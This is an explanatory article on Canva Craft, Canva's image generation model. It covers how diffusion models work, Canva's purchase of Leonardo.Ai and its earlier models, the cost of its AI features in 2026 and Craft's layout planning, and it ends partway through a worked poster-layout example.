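# Canva Craft, Canva's first in-house image generation model

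## Image generation models and Canva's business

Canva Craft is an image generation model, an AI system that turns a written description into a picture. Canva Research, the AI laboratory of the Australian design company Canva, built it with researchers from Leonardo.Ai, an image-generation company Canva bought in 2024. Canva released it on 22 October 2026, and Mirchandani (2026) reported the launch the same day in *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft*.

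Canva's customers mostly make designs that contain text, such as slides, posters, menus and social media posts. 송 (2026), in *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’*, a report for the South Korean news site Wikitree, connects Craft's design to the needs of this kind of work. An advertisement needs its product in a particular spot, a readable headline and empty space for a call to action. These needs are hard for the usual kind of image generator to meet because of how it works.

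### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators of the past several years are diffusion models. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at the University of California, Berkeley, published the recipe that many later systems follow in 2020. Developers begin with a very large collection of images, each with a caption. During training, a program takes one image, x₀, and mixes it with random noise:

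x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of random numbers the size of the image. The factor ᾱ_t runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only static remains, and t marks the position along that range. A neural network receives the noisy image, t and the caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, averaged over every position in the image. After enough examples, the estimates depend on the caption. Given a speckled image captioned "a lighthouse at dusk", the network estimates the noise whose removal would leave a lighthouse.

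Generation reverses this process. The user types a description, called the prompt, which a text encoder converts into numbers. The program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, the program removes part of that noise, and the two steps repeat on the slightly cleaner result. Early passes settle the large areas of light and dark, and later ones fill in edges and texture. The program commonly takes some tens of steps. Removing all the noise at once would be quicker but would produce a blur, because a single estimate made from pure static is roughly an average of all the pictures that would fit the prompt.

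Each of those steps runs the whole network, which often has billions of parameters, and no step can start until the previous one has finished. Forty steps therefore take about forty times as much computing time as one. Many systems also double the computation by running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerating the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

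Higher resolution also increases the amount of computation. Many current networks divide the picture into small patches and compare every patch with every other. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs. To reduce the computation, most systems run the diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, commonly with an eighth as many positions along each side, and then use a decoder to expand the result. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one in fewer steps.

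Image models can also use methods other than diffusion. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it. The amount of computation then depends on the number of pieces instead of the number of denoising steps, but one request still requires a long series of calculations.

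### Training and inference

Pre-training is the long first phase, on the huge general collection of captioned images. It produces a network that can draw most things people write captions about, in good taste and bad. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set that the developers choose, such as several thousand posters that designers rated highly. It can use the same arithmetic as pre-training.

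In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own images, a person or a second program scores them, and training shifts the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. This suits aims that no single reference picture can express. For example, thousands of different posters for a school concert would be acceptable, but they all have the right date and draw the eye to the title first. The danger is that the model learns whatever the score happens to reward, so the choice of scorer matters a great deal.

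Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. A developer pays a large sum to train each new model, then pays for inference every time the model generates an image. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI was supposed to power Canva's next act*, quotes Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who compares training to everything it takes to build a Ford F-150 truck, and inference to the petrol and the mechanic. With ordinary design software, one more person moving a text box around costs the provider almost nothing. In August 2026, the size of the computing bill for generated images led Canva to cut its growth forecast.

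### Why designs are harder than photographs

Nobody will notice a branch several pixels out of place in a generated photograph of a forest, but a poster that says "Saturday 19 March" instead of "Saturday 14 March" gives people the wrong date. The date error barely affects the training objective described above, which averages over the whole image, because the stroke that separates a 4 from a 9 covers a tiny part of it. The prompt may not help either. Text encoders usually split writing into common words and word fragments, so the network can receive "Saturday" as a single coded unit with no record of its eight letters. As a result, early diffusion models filled signs and book covers with shapes that looked like writing but spelled nothing.

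By 2026, the best models could mostly spell text correctly in images, at least for headlines and short passages in widely used languages. Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image model built on its Gemini 3 Pro language model, came out in November 2025, eleven months before Craft. Google said it could render anything from a tagline to a long paragraph, in several languages. Correct spelling was therefore no longer enough to distinguish a new model when Canva entered the market.

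Small print is harder to render. At eightfold compression, a line of text 20 pixels tall is only two and a half positions tall in the compressed image on which the diffusion runs, and the decoder has to rebuild every letter from those. Higher resolution helps by giving each letter more room, and Nano Banana Pro can produce images at up to 4K, about four thousand pixels across. But the more text a design contains, the more likely it is to include a mistake. If a model sets each line of a menu correctly 99 times in 100, and mistakes are independent, a forty-line menu comes out with no mistakes only about two times in three, so a restaurant owner would still need to proofread it.

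Alignment is also difficult for image generation models. Design software stores the position of each element as numbers, so two columns can share exactly the same left edge. A model that produces pixels directly has no such numbers, so its columns line up only as well as the patterns it learned from training images allow. Photographs help little with this, since very little in nature sits on a grid. Empty space is difficult because of a related gap in the training data. Captions describe what a picture contains and rarely mention areas left empty, such as plain sky across the top third. A model trained on such captions tends to fill the space intended for a headline.

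Several leading image models now pass the prompt through a large language model, which plans the layout before the final picture appears. Google's documentation for Nano Banana Pro also describes interim images that the system uses to refine the composition. By 2026, leading models could routinely produce a plausible infographic or event poster from a one-line prompt. Exact placement is harder to guarantee. A user can ask for a logo forty pixels from the edge on all twelve posters in a series, but someone still has to measure the resulting images to check its position.

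Edits are another problem. When a user asks a diffusion model to change one word, the system typically generates the whole picture again, using the old version as a guide. Unless the user has masked off the rest, any part of the picture can change, so editing a headline can slightly alter the face beneath it. 송 repeats a list of such faults in general-purpose image models from the magazine *Open*: smudged text, misplaced objects, and small corrections that alter parts the user wanted to keep. The list includes no measurements, and by October 2026 the complaint about smudged text no longer applied to the strongest models.

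The complaint about edits has more evidence behind it. *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, names it as one of the biggest frustrations that marketers report. First drafts come fast, but the rounds of review after them are still painful. This evidence is informal testimony from clients, though it concerns people who do the work for a living. Developers have worked on the problem directly. When OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, it emphasised precise editing and said that lighting, composition and people's likenesses would stay consistent from one edit to the next. Single edits have become much more dependable as a result. A campaign that goes through ten rounds of comments is more difficult, because small unintended changes can add up.

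Even a flawless edit leaves the user with a flat image, in which the headline is not a separate object. A design file keeps the headline as text, with a font, size and position, in a layer that the user can move without changing anything else. Canva's executives were making this point a year before Craft. In The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025), Danny Wu, the company's head of AI products, said that people making a presentation or a website want to tweak it and add to it, and that one prompt is not enough for this. Mehta (2025), in *Canva launches its own design model*, reports a similar argument from Canva's product head, who granted that newer models can edit flat images by prompt but saw limits to how far prompting can take a design. Although Canva's staff have a commercial reason to stress the need for an editor, they are right about the file. Better image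 models reduce the number of corrections a user has to make, but they do not by themselves turn pixels back into text boxes.

### Canva

Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded Canva in Sydney in 2013, according to 송. *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (Gordon, 2026) gives the year as 2012. Perkins is chief executive, Obrecht chief operating officer and Adams chief product officer. They wanted people with no design training to be able to produce something presentable, so Canva provides templates, which are ready-made designs with text, pictures and layout in place. A user opens Canva in a web browser or on a phone, picks a template, then replaces the words and images and rearranges them.

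Canva made its name with social media graphics, but its users have also created 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents, and they add nearly 3,000 presentations a minute, according to company figures cited in Gordon (2026), *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction*. Documents are now the third most popular type of design on the platform. Both formats are full of small text and repeated layouts, where an image model's weaknesses are most visible.

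Canva offers a free basic version and charges for a fuller one. At the end of 2025 it had 265 million monthly active users, 20% more than a year before, and 31.2 million paid users, according to Conrad, in *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*. About 12% of users therefore pay. To raise that share, Canva has introduced cheaper subscriptions in countries including Pakistan, Uruguay, Morocco and Jamaica, as TechBriefly (2026) reported. Annual recurring revenue from companies with more than 25 seats doubled during 2025 to $500 million.

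Reports on Canva use "revenue" for two different measures. Canva ended 2025 with $4 billion in annual recurring revenue, up from $3.5 billion that October. Annual recurring revenue takes subscription income at one moment and scales it up to a year, so for a growing company it exceeds what customers paid over the past twelve months. Gordon gives the $4 billion as Canva's revenue for 2025, which later figures make very unlikely. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $921.9 million, up 25.2% on the year, according to The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* (2026). That implies about $736 million in the same quarter of 2025, far below the quarterly average of $1 billion needed to reach $4 billion in a year. Four quarters at the 2026 level would total about $3.7 billion, still less than the recurring figure from six months earlier. Companies choose what to count as recurring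 revenue, which may explain the gap.

Canva remains a private company. Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026) gives 1,271 staff as 22% of the total, which implies that Canva employed about 5,800 people in early November 2026.

Canva could comfortably support so many free users while each extra one cost almost nothing to serve. Generative AI raises that cost, and Canva's prices have begun to reflect it. Obrecht told Gordon in April 2026 that free users would get Canva's basic AI and a small number of credits for premium models, while paid tiers would go up to $100 a month for "almost all-you-can-eat" use. He also said that venture capital can pay for free users' requests only for so long, and that a company with 265 million monthly users has to own its models and the infrastructure that runs them. Canva had by then been acting on that view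 for almost two years, since it bought Leonardo.Ai. Leonardo.Ai's staff became the initial members of a research division that now has more than 120 people, according to Capital Brief, an Australian business publication.

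## Leonardo.Ai and Canva's models before Craft

Canva offered its users an image generator well before it owned an image model. The generator ran on Stable Diffusion, according to *Canva has a shiny new text-to-image generator*, a news report from October 2024. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and its developers let anyone download the trained parameters, so Canva and any competitor could run a copy without paying to train a model. Canva could also fine-tune its copy, but the developers had already chosen the network's design and most of its training data. For video, Canva used technology from the American company Runway, according to heise online's *Design app*.

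Leonardo.Ai, which JJ Fiasson founded in October 2022, similarly began by offering Stable Diffusion through its own website and later trained its own model, Phoenix. Users typed a prompt and chose a look, from realistic photographs to anime. They could also add a rough sketch, which the system combined with the prompt to make a photorealistic picture. Tech.co's *Canva Buys Generative AI Start-Up Leonardo.Ai* describes this tool as popular. Customers could train custom versions on their own image collections, so a games studio could generate new characters in the style of its existing ones.

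According to Canva, the site had more than 19 million registered users by July 2024, and they had made over a billion images in 18 months. That averages about 1.8 million images a day.

### The purchase of Leonardo.Ai

Goldman (2024) reported in *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn* that Leonardo.Ai had raised nearly $39 million. TechFinitive's *Canva acquires Leonardo.Ai to supercharge AI toolbox* gives $47 million for a single round at the end of 2023. The figures conflict if both are in US dollars, but the second is probably in Australian dollars, which would make the round worth about US$31 million. Blackbird Ventures, an early investor in Canva, led the round.

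Leonardo.Ai was discussing another funding round with venture capital firms in 2024 when it sold itself to Canva instead, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva*. Fiasson said the attraction was computing power. He said each researcher needs some, and a team with more of it can run more experiments at once.

Canva announced plans to buy Leonardo.Ai on 29 July 2024. The deal probably closed in the first half of August, since K&L Gates (2024), the law firm that advised Leonardo.Ai, published a notice about the sale on 15 August. Canva did not give a price. Sacra's *Canva Becomes AI Stack Owner* puts the price at $370 million, more than nine times what Leonardo.Ai had raised, but this figure is unconfirmed.

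PhoneArena's *Hit design app Canva expands AI repertoire* reported that all 120 Leonardo.Ai employees, including the executives, joined Canva. They also gained access to licensed content from Canva Creators, a programme through which outside designers supply Canva with templates and other material. Canva promised to keep investing in Leonardo.Ai's own site. Leonardo.Ai was still operating as a separate entity two months after the sale, and it still had its own accounts in 2026. That year, according to 송, fraudsters exploited the link between the two services to collect free AI tokens and resell them.

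The purchase also brought a reputational problem, because Leonardo.Ai had been criticized for a system that could generate deepfake pornography. Goldman's headline, however, describes the safeguards as "tightened" by the time of the sale.

Canva said it made the deal to gain research capacity and a model it could build into Magic Studio, its set of AI tools. According to Sacra, Canva went from reselling AI features to owning the technology behind them. That is at least partly true of image generation, but much less true of Canva's AI as a whole. Canva was still using Runway's technology for video that October, and in August 2026 Melanie Perkins said the company had been relying too heavily on frontier models, the most capable models available, which companies like Canva usually pay large AI laboratories to use.

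### Phoenix and Dream Lab

Phoenix generates images from written prompts. When Canva announced the purchase, it said the model followed prompts closely and produced coherent, accurate text inside images, but it published no measurements with these claims. The claim about text helps explain Phoenix's appeal to a design company.

On 22 October 2024, less than three months after announcing the deal, Canva introduced Dream Lab, an image generator inside its editor that ran on Phoenix (Canva, 2024). Phoenix already existed in July, so Dream Lab's launch involved no new image model from Canva's own researchers.

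A Dream Lab user types a description and picks one of more than 15 styles, such as "3D render" or "illustration". The user can also supply a picture as a style reference, which influences how the new image looks, while the prompt determines what it shows. Canva's example was a company that wants stock photographs in its house style. Dream Lab returns several variations. Canva also promoted it for portraits and for scenes with several subjects, which are harder because the model has to keep each person's features and position separate.

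All of these are pictures to place in a design. Someone making a poster could generate the background in Dream Lab, but would normally add the headline and date in Canva's editor, where the text stayed editable. Craft, which reached users through Dream Lab exactly two years later, can produce the whole poster as one image.

### The Canva Design Model

In October 2025 Canva released the Canva Design Model, which turns a written request into a layered design instead of a flat image. For a concert poster, it would return objects such as a background, a photograph and a text box containing the date, so the user could retype the date if it changed.

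The same structure makes edits by prompt more reliable. In Canva AI 2.0, the conversational, agent-based version of Canva released in April 2026, a user can ask for a new headline or a different photograph, and according to Canva, only that element changes. This is plausible because software that stores the headline as an object can replace its text without redrawing anything else.

In March 2026 Canva extended the Design Model to accept flat images. The resulting feature, Magic Layers, turns a finished picture into an editable design. This is harder than creating a layered design from a prompt, because the picture contains no record of how it was made. The system has to work out where each object ends, read the lettering and choose a font that matches. It also has to guess what was behind each object and fill it in, since moving a vase would otherwise leave a hole in the table.

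Magic Layers also makes Craft images editable. Craft's output is flat, so Canva still needs the older technology to let users rearrange the elements of an image.

### The models Canva listed in April 2026

With Canva AI 2.0, Canva listed three more models, each with its own name in front. Canva Lucid Origin generates images from prompts, as Phoenix does. Canva Proteus performs style transfer, which redraws a picture in a different style while keeping its subject, such as turning a product photograph into a watercolour. Canva I2V ("image to video") turns a still image into a video clip. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the list and Canva's claim that its models were up to seven times faster and 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models.

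Lucid Origin predates Canva's April announcement. In August 2025, a year after Leonardo.Ai's staff joined Canva, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare added Lucid Origin and Phoenix to the models that its customers could use in their own software. Cloudflare listed both under Leonardo.Ai's name, which suggests that Leonardo.Ai's staff made Lucid Origin. In the April announcement, Canva credited the models to its "frontier AI lab" and did not mention Leonardo.Ai. More than 100 researchers worked in the lab under the name Canva Original Research and Exploration, or CORE. By the time of Craft, Canva was using the name Canva Research.

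It is uncertain how much Leonardo.Ai contributed to this laboratory beyond its initial members. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’: Canva launches Canva AI 2.0* reports that buying Leonardo.Ai made it possible for Canva to rebuild its product, but the article draws on a press release and a briefing from Canva, so this is close to the company's own account. Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* makes the same connection. Fortune (2026) credits Canva's acquisitions, including Leonardo.Ai, Simtheory and Ortto, with helping it produce its own models. However, Canva had bought Simtheory and Ortto only the week before, so of the three, only Leonardo.Ai could have contributed much to models that were already finished.

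Canva said its first generation of models took more than two years to develop, and that by April 2026 it could train, test and release a new model in as little as a month. Counting back more than two years from April 2026 suggests that the work began before Canva bought Leonardo.Ai. Either Canva already had researchers working on these models, or it was including work that Leonardo.Ai did as an independent company. The first explanation is quite possible, because in 2021 Canva bought Kaleido, an Austrian company whose software removes backgrounds from photographs.

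### In what sense Craft was the first

Canva therefore owned at least two image generation models before it released Craft, and coverage of the launch differs on why Craft counts as a first. *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* (久遠, 2026), a report for a Japanese media-industry site, calls it the first model that Canva developed in-house. *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) calls it the company's "first-ever publicly available image generation model". Canva's launch post, which 송 quotes, called it the first frontier model built specifically for design.

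Hale's version is wrong on any ordinary reading. Canva users had been generating images with Phoenix since October 2024, and Leonardo.Ai's customers had used it before that. Hale's version is also wrong if "publicly available" means that outside programmers can connect their own software to the model, because Cloudflare's customers could already do that with both Phoenix and Lucid Origin. Craft was not the first image generation model to carry Canva's name either, since Canva had listed "Canva Lucid Origin" six months earlier.

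"In-house" is harder to judge, because it depends on whether Leonardo.Ai counts as part of Canva. Phoenix can be excluded because Leonardo.Ai built it while still an independent company. Lucid Origin came out after the purchase, when Leonardo.Ai's researchers were Canva employees. In April 2026, Canva called it proprietary and cited it as evidence of what its laboratory could do. If Lucid Origin was an in-house model then, Craft cannot be the first in October. Canva's claim is true only if "in-house" means made by the central laboratory and excludes models Leonardo.Ai developed under its own brand.

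송 says more precisely that Canva designed and trained Craft itself from scratch. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters, so everything the network can draw comes from the developer's own training run. Many companies have instead fine-tuned a network that someone else trained, such as Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning can change a model's style a great deal at a small fraction of the cost, but the result keeps many of the original's strengths and weaknesses. A company that trains from scratch pays for the whole process but chooses the network's structure and all of its data.

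The claim is therefore most defensible if it means that Craft is the first image generation model that Canva Research, rather than Leonardo.Ai, designed and trained from scratch. That would be a change from 2024, when Canva bought a model that another company had already finished. This still rests on Canva's own account, which an outsider could check only with the training records or the parameters of Craft and its predecessors. The claim would be false if Canva Research had trained Lucid Origin from scratch, which the Cloudflare listing makes unlikely but does not rule out.

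The launch post's term "frontier" has no agreed threshold, so a company can apply it to any model it considers strong enough. The description "built for design" is not unique to Craft. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, had already described the Canva Design Model as the first foundation model built specifically to understand the structure of a design. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Both claims can hold for Canva's own products, since the Design Model produces layered files and Craft produces images. They are harder to defend for the industry as a whole, because Recraft had been selling image models for professional designers since at least 2024.

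### Leonardo.Ai's part in Craft

Researchers from Leonardo.Ai helped develop Craft, according to a report in The AI Insider that 송 cites. This is the best-documented link between the company and the model. It is unclear how many researchers were involved or which parts of the model they worked on. Their number can't be inferred from the size of the two groups. Leonardo.Ai had 120 employees when Canva bought it, and Canva's research division had a similar number in April 2026, but Leonardo.Ai's total included designers and engineers who may have kept working on its website.

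Fiasson, now Canva's head of generative AI, spoke for the company at Craft's launch. He said the model does especially well on work that needs perfect layout and lettering, and that it also renders people and landscapes to a high standard. His position does not establish whether he led the project, chose its two-stage design or mainly supplied the staff and computing power.

If Canva means "from scratch" strictly, Craft did not start from the parameters of Phoenix or Lucid Origin. Its developers could still have reused other technology, including the code that spreads training across thousands of chips, the programs that caption images, and the filters that remove bad examples. They could also have trained Craft on images generated by an older model, which would pass on some of that model's characteristics without copying its parameters. Canva has not documented any such reuse. Even without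 it, researchers who had built Phoenix would have brought practical knowledge of what tends to go wrong.

The 2024 deal gave Leonardo.Ai's team access to Canva's licensed content, and Canva says it trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own library. In return, Leonardo.Ai could have supplied more than a billion generated images and their prompts, perhaps with a record of which images users kept. This data would be useful for teaching a model what people prefer, but there is no public evidence that Canva used it for Craft.

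## The cost of Canva's AI features in 2026

Canva introduced Canva AI 2.0 in April 2026. Melanie Perkins called it the company's biggest launch ever, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features to power end-to-end design process*. Canva's earlier AI features each did one job. For example, Dream Lab made pictures, and a separate tool drafted presentations. In the new version, the user types or speaks a goal and the software chooses the tools.

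In Canva's example, a user asks for a campaign across several channels to launch a range of summer products, and the system plans it and produces a design for each channel. The system can search the web and draw on the user's Gmail, Slack messages and Zoom transcripts. It also runs scheduled jobs, such as making a batch of social media posts every Friday and translating them into ten languages. These jobs use computing power even when the user is offline.

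### Why one request needs many calls

Canva spent two years rebuilding its product so that an AI agent could use it. Capital Brief reported that Canva's engineers turned every feature into an API call, a command that another program can send. The agent uses a language model to read the user's request, send a command, read the result and choose the next command. Cliff Obrecht said Canva had to teach its agent "what to call, when and which to call".

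A campaign with an email, a poster and three social media posts might need a plan, a web search, five pieces of text, five images and several checks. Some of these steps are ordinary software operations and cost very little. Others run a language or image model, and if Canva rents that model from another company, it pays for each call.

Calls to the language model also tend to get longer as the job goes on. The model usually keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends the whole conversation again, including the results of earlier steps. Suppose the first call contains c tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge, and each later call adds d more. The total number of tokens sent in n calls is then:

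n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

If the first call uses 5,000 tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, 20 calls use 290,000 tokens in total, 58 times as many as the first call alone. Providers often discount repeated text, which reduces the increase in cost. At an illustrative average price of $2 per million tokens, the job would cost 58 cents before the system made any images.

Canva's second-quarter revenue of $921.9 million was about $307 million a month, or $1.16 for each of its 265 million monthly users, so two such jobs a month would use up all the revenue from an average user. If paid users account for all the revenue, each brings in about $10 a month, enough for 17 jobs. Because the subscription price is fixed, the heaviest users can cost more than they pay, and even Canva's "almost all-you-can-eat" plan limits the use of its most powerful models.

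### Canva's claims for its own models

Against this background, Obrecht argued in April that Canva had to own its models and the infrastructure that runs them. He also told Gordon that Canva was looking into running some AI on users' own devices, which would move part of the computing cost from Canva to its customers.

Canva's claim that its models were up to seven times faster and 30 times cheaper combined the best results of different models. It gave these figures for each one, relative to comparable frontier models:

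| Model | Task | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva Lucid Origin | Generating images | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper |
| Canva I2V | Turning images into video | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper |
| Canva Proteus | Changing an image's style | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper |

Canva did not name the models it used for comparison or say how it measured cost. If it compared its own computing cost with another company's selling price, part of the difference would be the seller's profit and research spending, and Canva's own research spending would be left out. The comparison also depends on quality, because the saving shrinks if users have to generate an image several times to get one they can use. Large savings are still plausible, since a small model for one task needs much less computation than a large general one.

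All three models work with images or video, and none could plan a campaign or write its text. The saving on a whole job therefore depends on how much of its cost comes from images. If images account for half the cost and become 30 times cheaper while other costs stay the same, the total falls by only about 48%.

### The forecast cut in August

Canva first offered Canva AI 2.0 as a research preview to the first million users who found it on the homepage, and planned to widen access over the following weeks. In early August, it told investors that it had slowed the rollout and expected revenue to grow 20% in 2026 instead of 30%. Second-quarter revenue grew 25.2% from a year earlier but missed Canva's internal target, according to *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026).

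Perkins said demand for the new features had "significantly exceeded" expectations. In an email quoted in *Canva was the rare startup that grew fast and made money* (Osmonbekov, 2026), she said Canva had chosen to slow the rollout while it rebuilt the system and reduced the cost of each task. Some growth in demand should have been easy to foresee, since an executive said at the April launch that use of Canva AI had tripled over the previous year. It was probably harder to predict how much people would ask of an agent that could do whole jobs.

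Higher costs affected revenue indirectly. Canva had expected the rollout to bring in paying subscribers, The Information reported, so delaying it also delayed their payments. Four quarters at the level of the second quarter of 2025 would come to about $2.9 billion, so the ten percentage points of lost growth amount to roughly $300 million. The new forecast of 20% growth for the year also implies a sharp slowdown. If revenue grew 25% in the first half of 2026, it would grow only about 15% or 16% in the second half.

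Competition, which Perkins's explanation leaves out, may also have contributed. The Information reported that more Canva users had turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI released an image model in April that was better at useful designs such as posters. The Information cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and did not say how many users switched. Competition would be harder to fix, because making Canva's features cheaper would not by itself bring back users who preferred ChatGPT's posters.

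Canva's own models were supposed to keep costs down, but they were not ready in time for the rollout, so Canva still depended on more expensive outside models when demand rose. This account comes from The Information, as relayed by 董 in *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also reports that Obrecht told colleagues AI had sharply raised the cost of serving free users.

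The delay is hard to reconcile with Canva's April announcement, which presented its models as a central part of Canva AI 2.0. At least one image model, Lucid Origin, had been in use since 2025. Canva may have lacked the computing capacity to run its models for everyone, or it may have judged that outside models gave better results in the new system. It may also have been waiting for newer models. Having a cheap model in April did not mean that Canva could use it throughout the product by the summer.

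### How far the bill fell

Perkins told Osmonbekov that Canva had cut the cost per task by nearly 90% since the April launch, and that Canva AI users were creating three times as many designs as with the previous version. If cost per task falls by 90% and the number of tasks triples, the total bill is:

0.1 × 3 = 0.3

The bill falls by 70% instead of 90%. Use would have to grow tenfold to cancel the saving.

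This example only illustrates the mechanism, because Perkins's two figures have different baselines. The fall in cost is measured from the launch of Canva AI 2.0, while the rise in use is relative to the older version of Canva AI. An agent's tasks probably cost more at launch than the older version's simpler ones. If they cost ten times as much, a 90% cut would only return the cost per task to its old level, and three times as many tasks would triple the old bill. The figures also use different units, since one design can take several tasks.

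The number of users matters even more. If one million people have access at first and later users are just as active, expanding access to ten million people, less than 4% of Canva's monthly users, would cancel out a 90% cut in the cost per task. Later users would probably use the system less than the early enthusiasts, but a full rollout could still cost far more than the preview did.

### Two lower valuations

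Estimates of Canva's value fell soon after the forecast cut. Canva is a private company, so its shares have no daily market price, and investment funds that own them have to estimate their value. This estimate is called a mark. On 14 August, the Australian Financial Review reported that Blackbird and Airtree, two of Canva's longest-standing investors, had lowered their mark from $42 billion to $34.9 billion, a fall of 17%. State of AI's *AI Cost Canva $7 Billion and Its 2026 Listing* (2026) reports that they commissioned independent assessments before lowering it.

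Canva also has an internal valuation, prepared by an independent valuer, that sets the price at which employees can sell their shares. It fell about 20% over the year to August, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion. *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot* (Shilovsky, 2026) gives the earlier figure as $40 billion, which may be rounded or come from a different date.

The $42 billion came from a sale of employees' shares in August 2025, whereas both new figures are estimates. That sale valued Canva at about 14 times its annualized revenue (the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four). The investors' new valuation is about 9.5 times the equivalent figure for 2026. Revenue had grown, so the lower valuation must reflect weaker expectations of future growth or profit, or lower prices for software companies in general.

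Software companies' share prices had fallen. By April 2026, shares in Adobe, which makes Photoshop, were down more than 30% in a year, and Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites, had lost almost 85% of its value since it went public. Obrecht said then that Canva's shares were still trading at the $42 billion valuation. The August valuations may therefore have been partly a delayed response to the wider fall, as well as a response to the news about AI costs.

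The lower valuations matter most for Canva's plans to go public, possibly in 2027. Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University, told Shilovsky that slower growth and higher costs make a high valuation harder to defend, but that Canva is profitable and doesn't urgently need the money. Derek Hernandez, the PitchBook analyst, thought Canva had slowed the rollout partly to protect its profits before a listing. Canva later announced its first job cuts, according to The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems*.

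### Owning or renting a model

A company that rents a model pays for each use and has few other costs. An owner pays researchers and trains the model before anyone can use it, but each use is then cheaper. If F is the owner's fixed cost per year, p the rental price of an image and c the owner's cost of running the model for one image, owning is cheaper when the number of images per year exceeds:

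N = F / (p − c)

As an illustration, suppose that Canva spends $100 million a year on researchers and training, that renting a model costs 3 cents an image, and that its own model is 30 times cheaper to run, at 0.1 cents. Canva would need to generate about 3.4 billion images a year to break even, or 13 for each of its monthly users. Leonardo.Ai's site was producing roughly 670 million images a year before Canva bought it, about a fifth of the number needed.

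Falling rental prices weaken the case for owning. If the price in this example dropped from 3 cents to 1 cent, Canva would need 11 billion images a year to break even, or 42 per user. Prices for a given level of quality have tended to fall quickly as AI companies compete and find more efficient methods. A company that rents gets these reductions without doing research, and can switch when a better model comes out. An owner has to keep paying for new models to stay competitive. It also needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and some will sit idle the rest of the time.

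Canva has reasons to own models even if doing so saves little money. The AI labs that sell access to the best models increasingly compete with it, as the report about ChatGPT's posters suggests, and they can raise prices or keep new features for their own products. With its own model, Canva can also choose the training data and focus on layout and lettering, which a general-purpose supplier may not prioritise.

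Figma faced similar costs in the same week, but it let customers use AI tools that were still in testing for free and covered the inference costs itself. Its free-cash-flow margin, the share of revenue left as cash after running costs and investment, fell from 27% in the first quarter to 14% in the second. Hernandez said that the two companies had "hit the same wall". Because Canva limited access, the effect there was slower growth rather than a lower margin.

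The comparison has limits, since free cash flow can vary from quarter to quarter for other reasons, such as the timing of large payments. Figma also forecast that its revenue growth would slow from 48% to 36%, but The Information linked this to the company's difficulty making money from new AI tools, which is a different problem from the cost of running them. Figma's shares fell about 15% after the results.

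Figma is also building its own models, and its new agent combines them with frontier models. Canva can save the most with a similar mix, owning its image models while continuing to rent language models for the hardest planning. Generating images is a narrow task that Canva's users repeat in huge numbers, so the fixed cost of training a model is spread over many images. Planning a campaign takes broader abilities, and a general language model that could compete with the best would cost far more to train.

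## How Craft plans an image before rendering it

Craft makes an image in two stages, according to Canva's brief account, which EconoTimes summarises in *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering*. A planning model sets the visual relationships within the composition and the position of the text, and a rendering model then turns this plan into a picture. Canva says this architecture also allows more targeted changes to single elements while the rest of the composition stays intact.

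A plan has to specify several details that a prompt usually leaves open: the elements, the position and size of each, and the exact wording of any text. It also needs an order of emphasis, so that a reader notices the headline before the address.

### A plan for a bakery poster

Canva has not published one of Craft's plans, so the plan below is an illustration and its format is not Craft's own. Suppose a user asks for "a poster for the opening of a bakery at 12 Alder Street on Saturday 6 February at 8 am, with a round sourdough loaf and room for a price sticker". The prompt contains the facts but no headline, and its only instruction about layout is a loose one. A planning model could turn it into five entries, each with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the element sits:

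| Emphasis | Element | Content | Box as fractions | Box in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headline | "Fresh bread on Alder Street" | 0.10, 0.06, 0.90, 0.20 | 160, 120, 1440, 400 |
| 2 | Picture | Round sourdough loaf on a board | 0.15, 0.28, 0.85, 0.74 | 240, 560, 1360, 1480 |
| 3 | Date | "Saturday 6 February, 8 am" | 0.10, 0.80, 0.62, 0.87 | 160, 1600, 992, 1740 |
| 4 | Address | "12 Alder Street" | 0.10, 0.89, 0.62, 0.94 | 160, 1780, 992, 1880 |
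| None | Empty space | Room for the sticker | 0.68, 0.80, 0.90, 0.94 | 1088, 1600, 1440, 1880 |

The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges, measured from the top left corner of the poster. For a poster W pixels wide and H pixels high, the conversion is:

x in pixels = x · W, y in pixels = y · H

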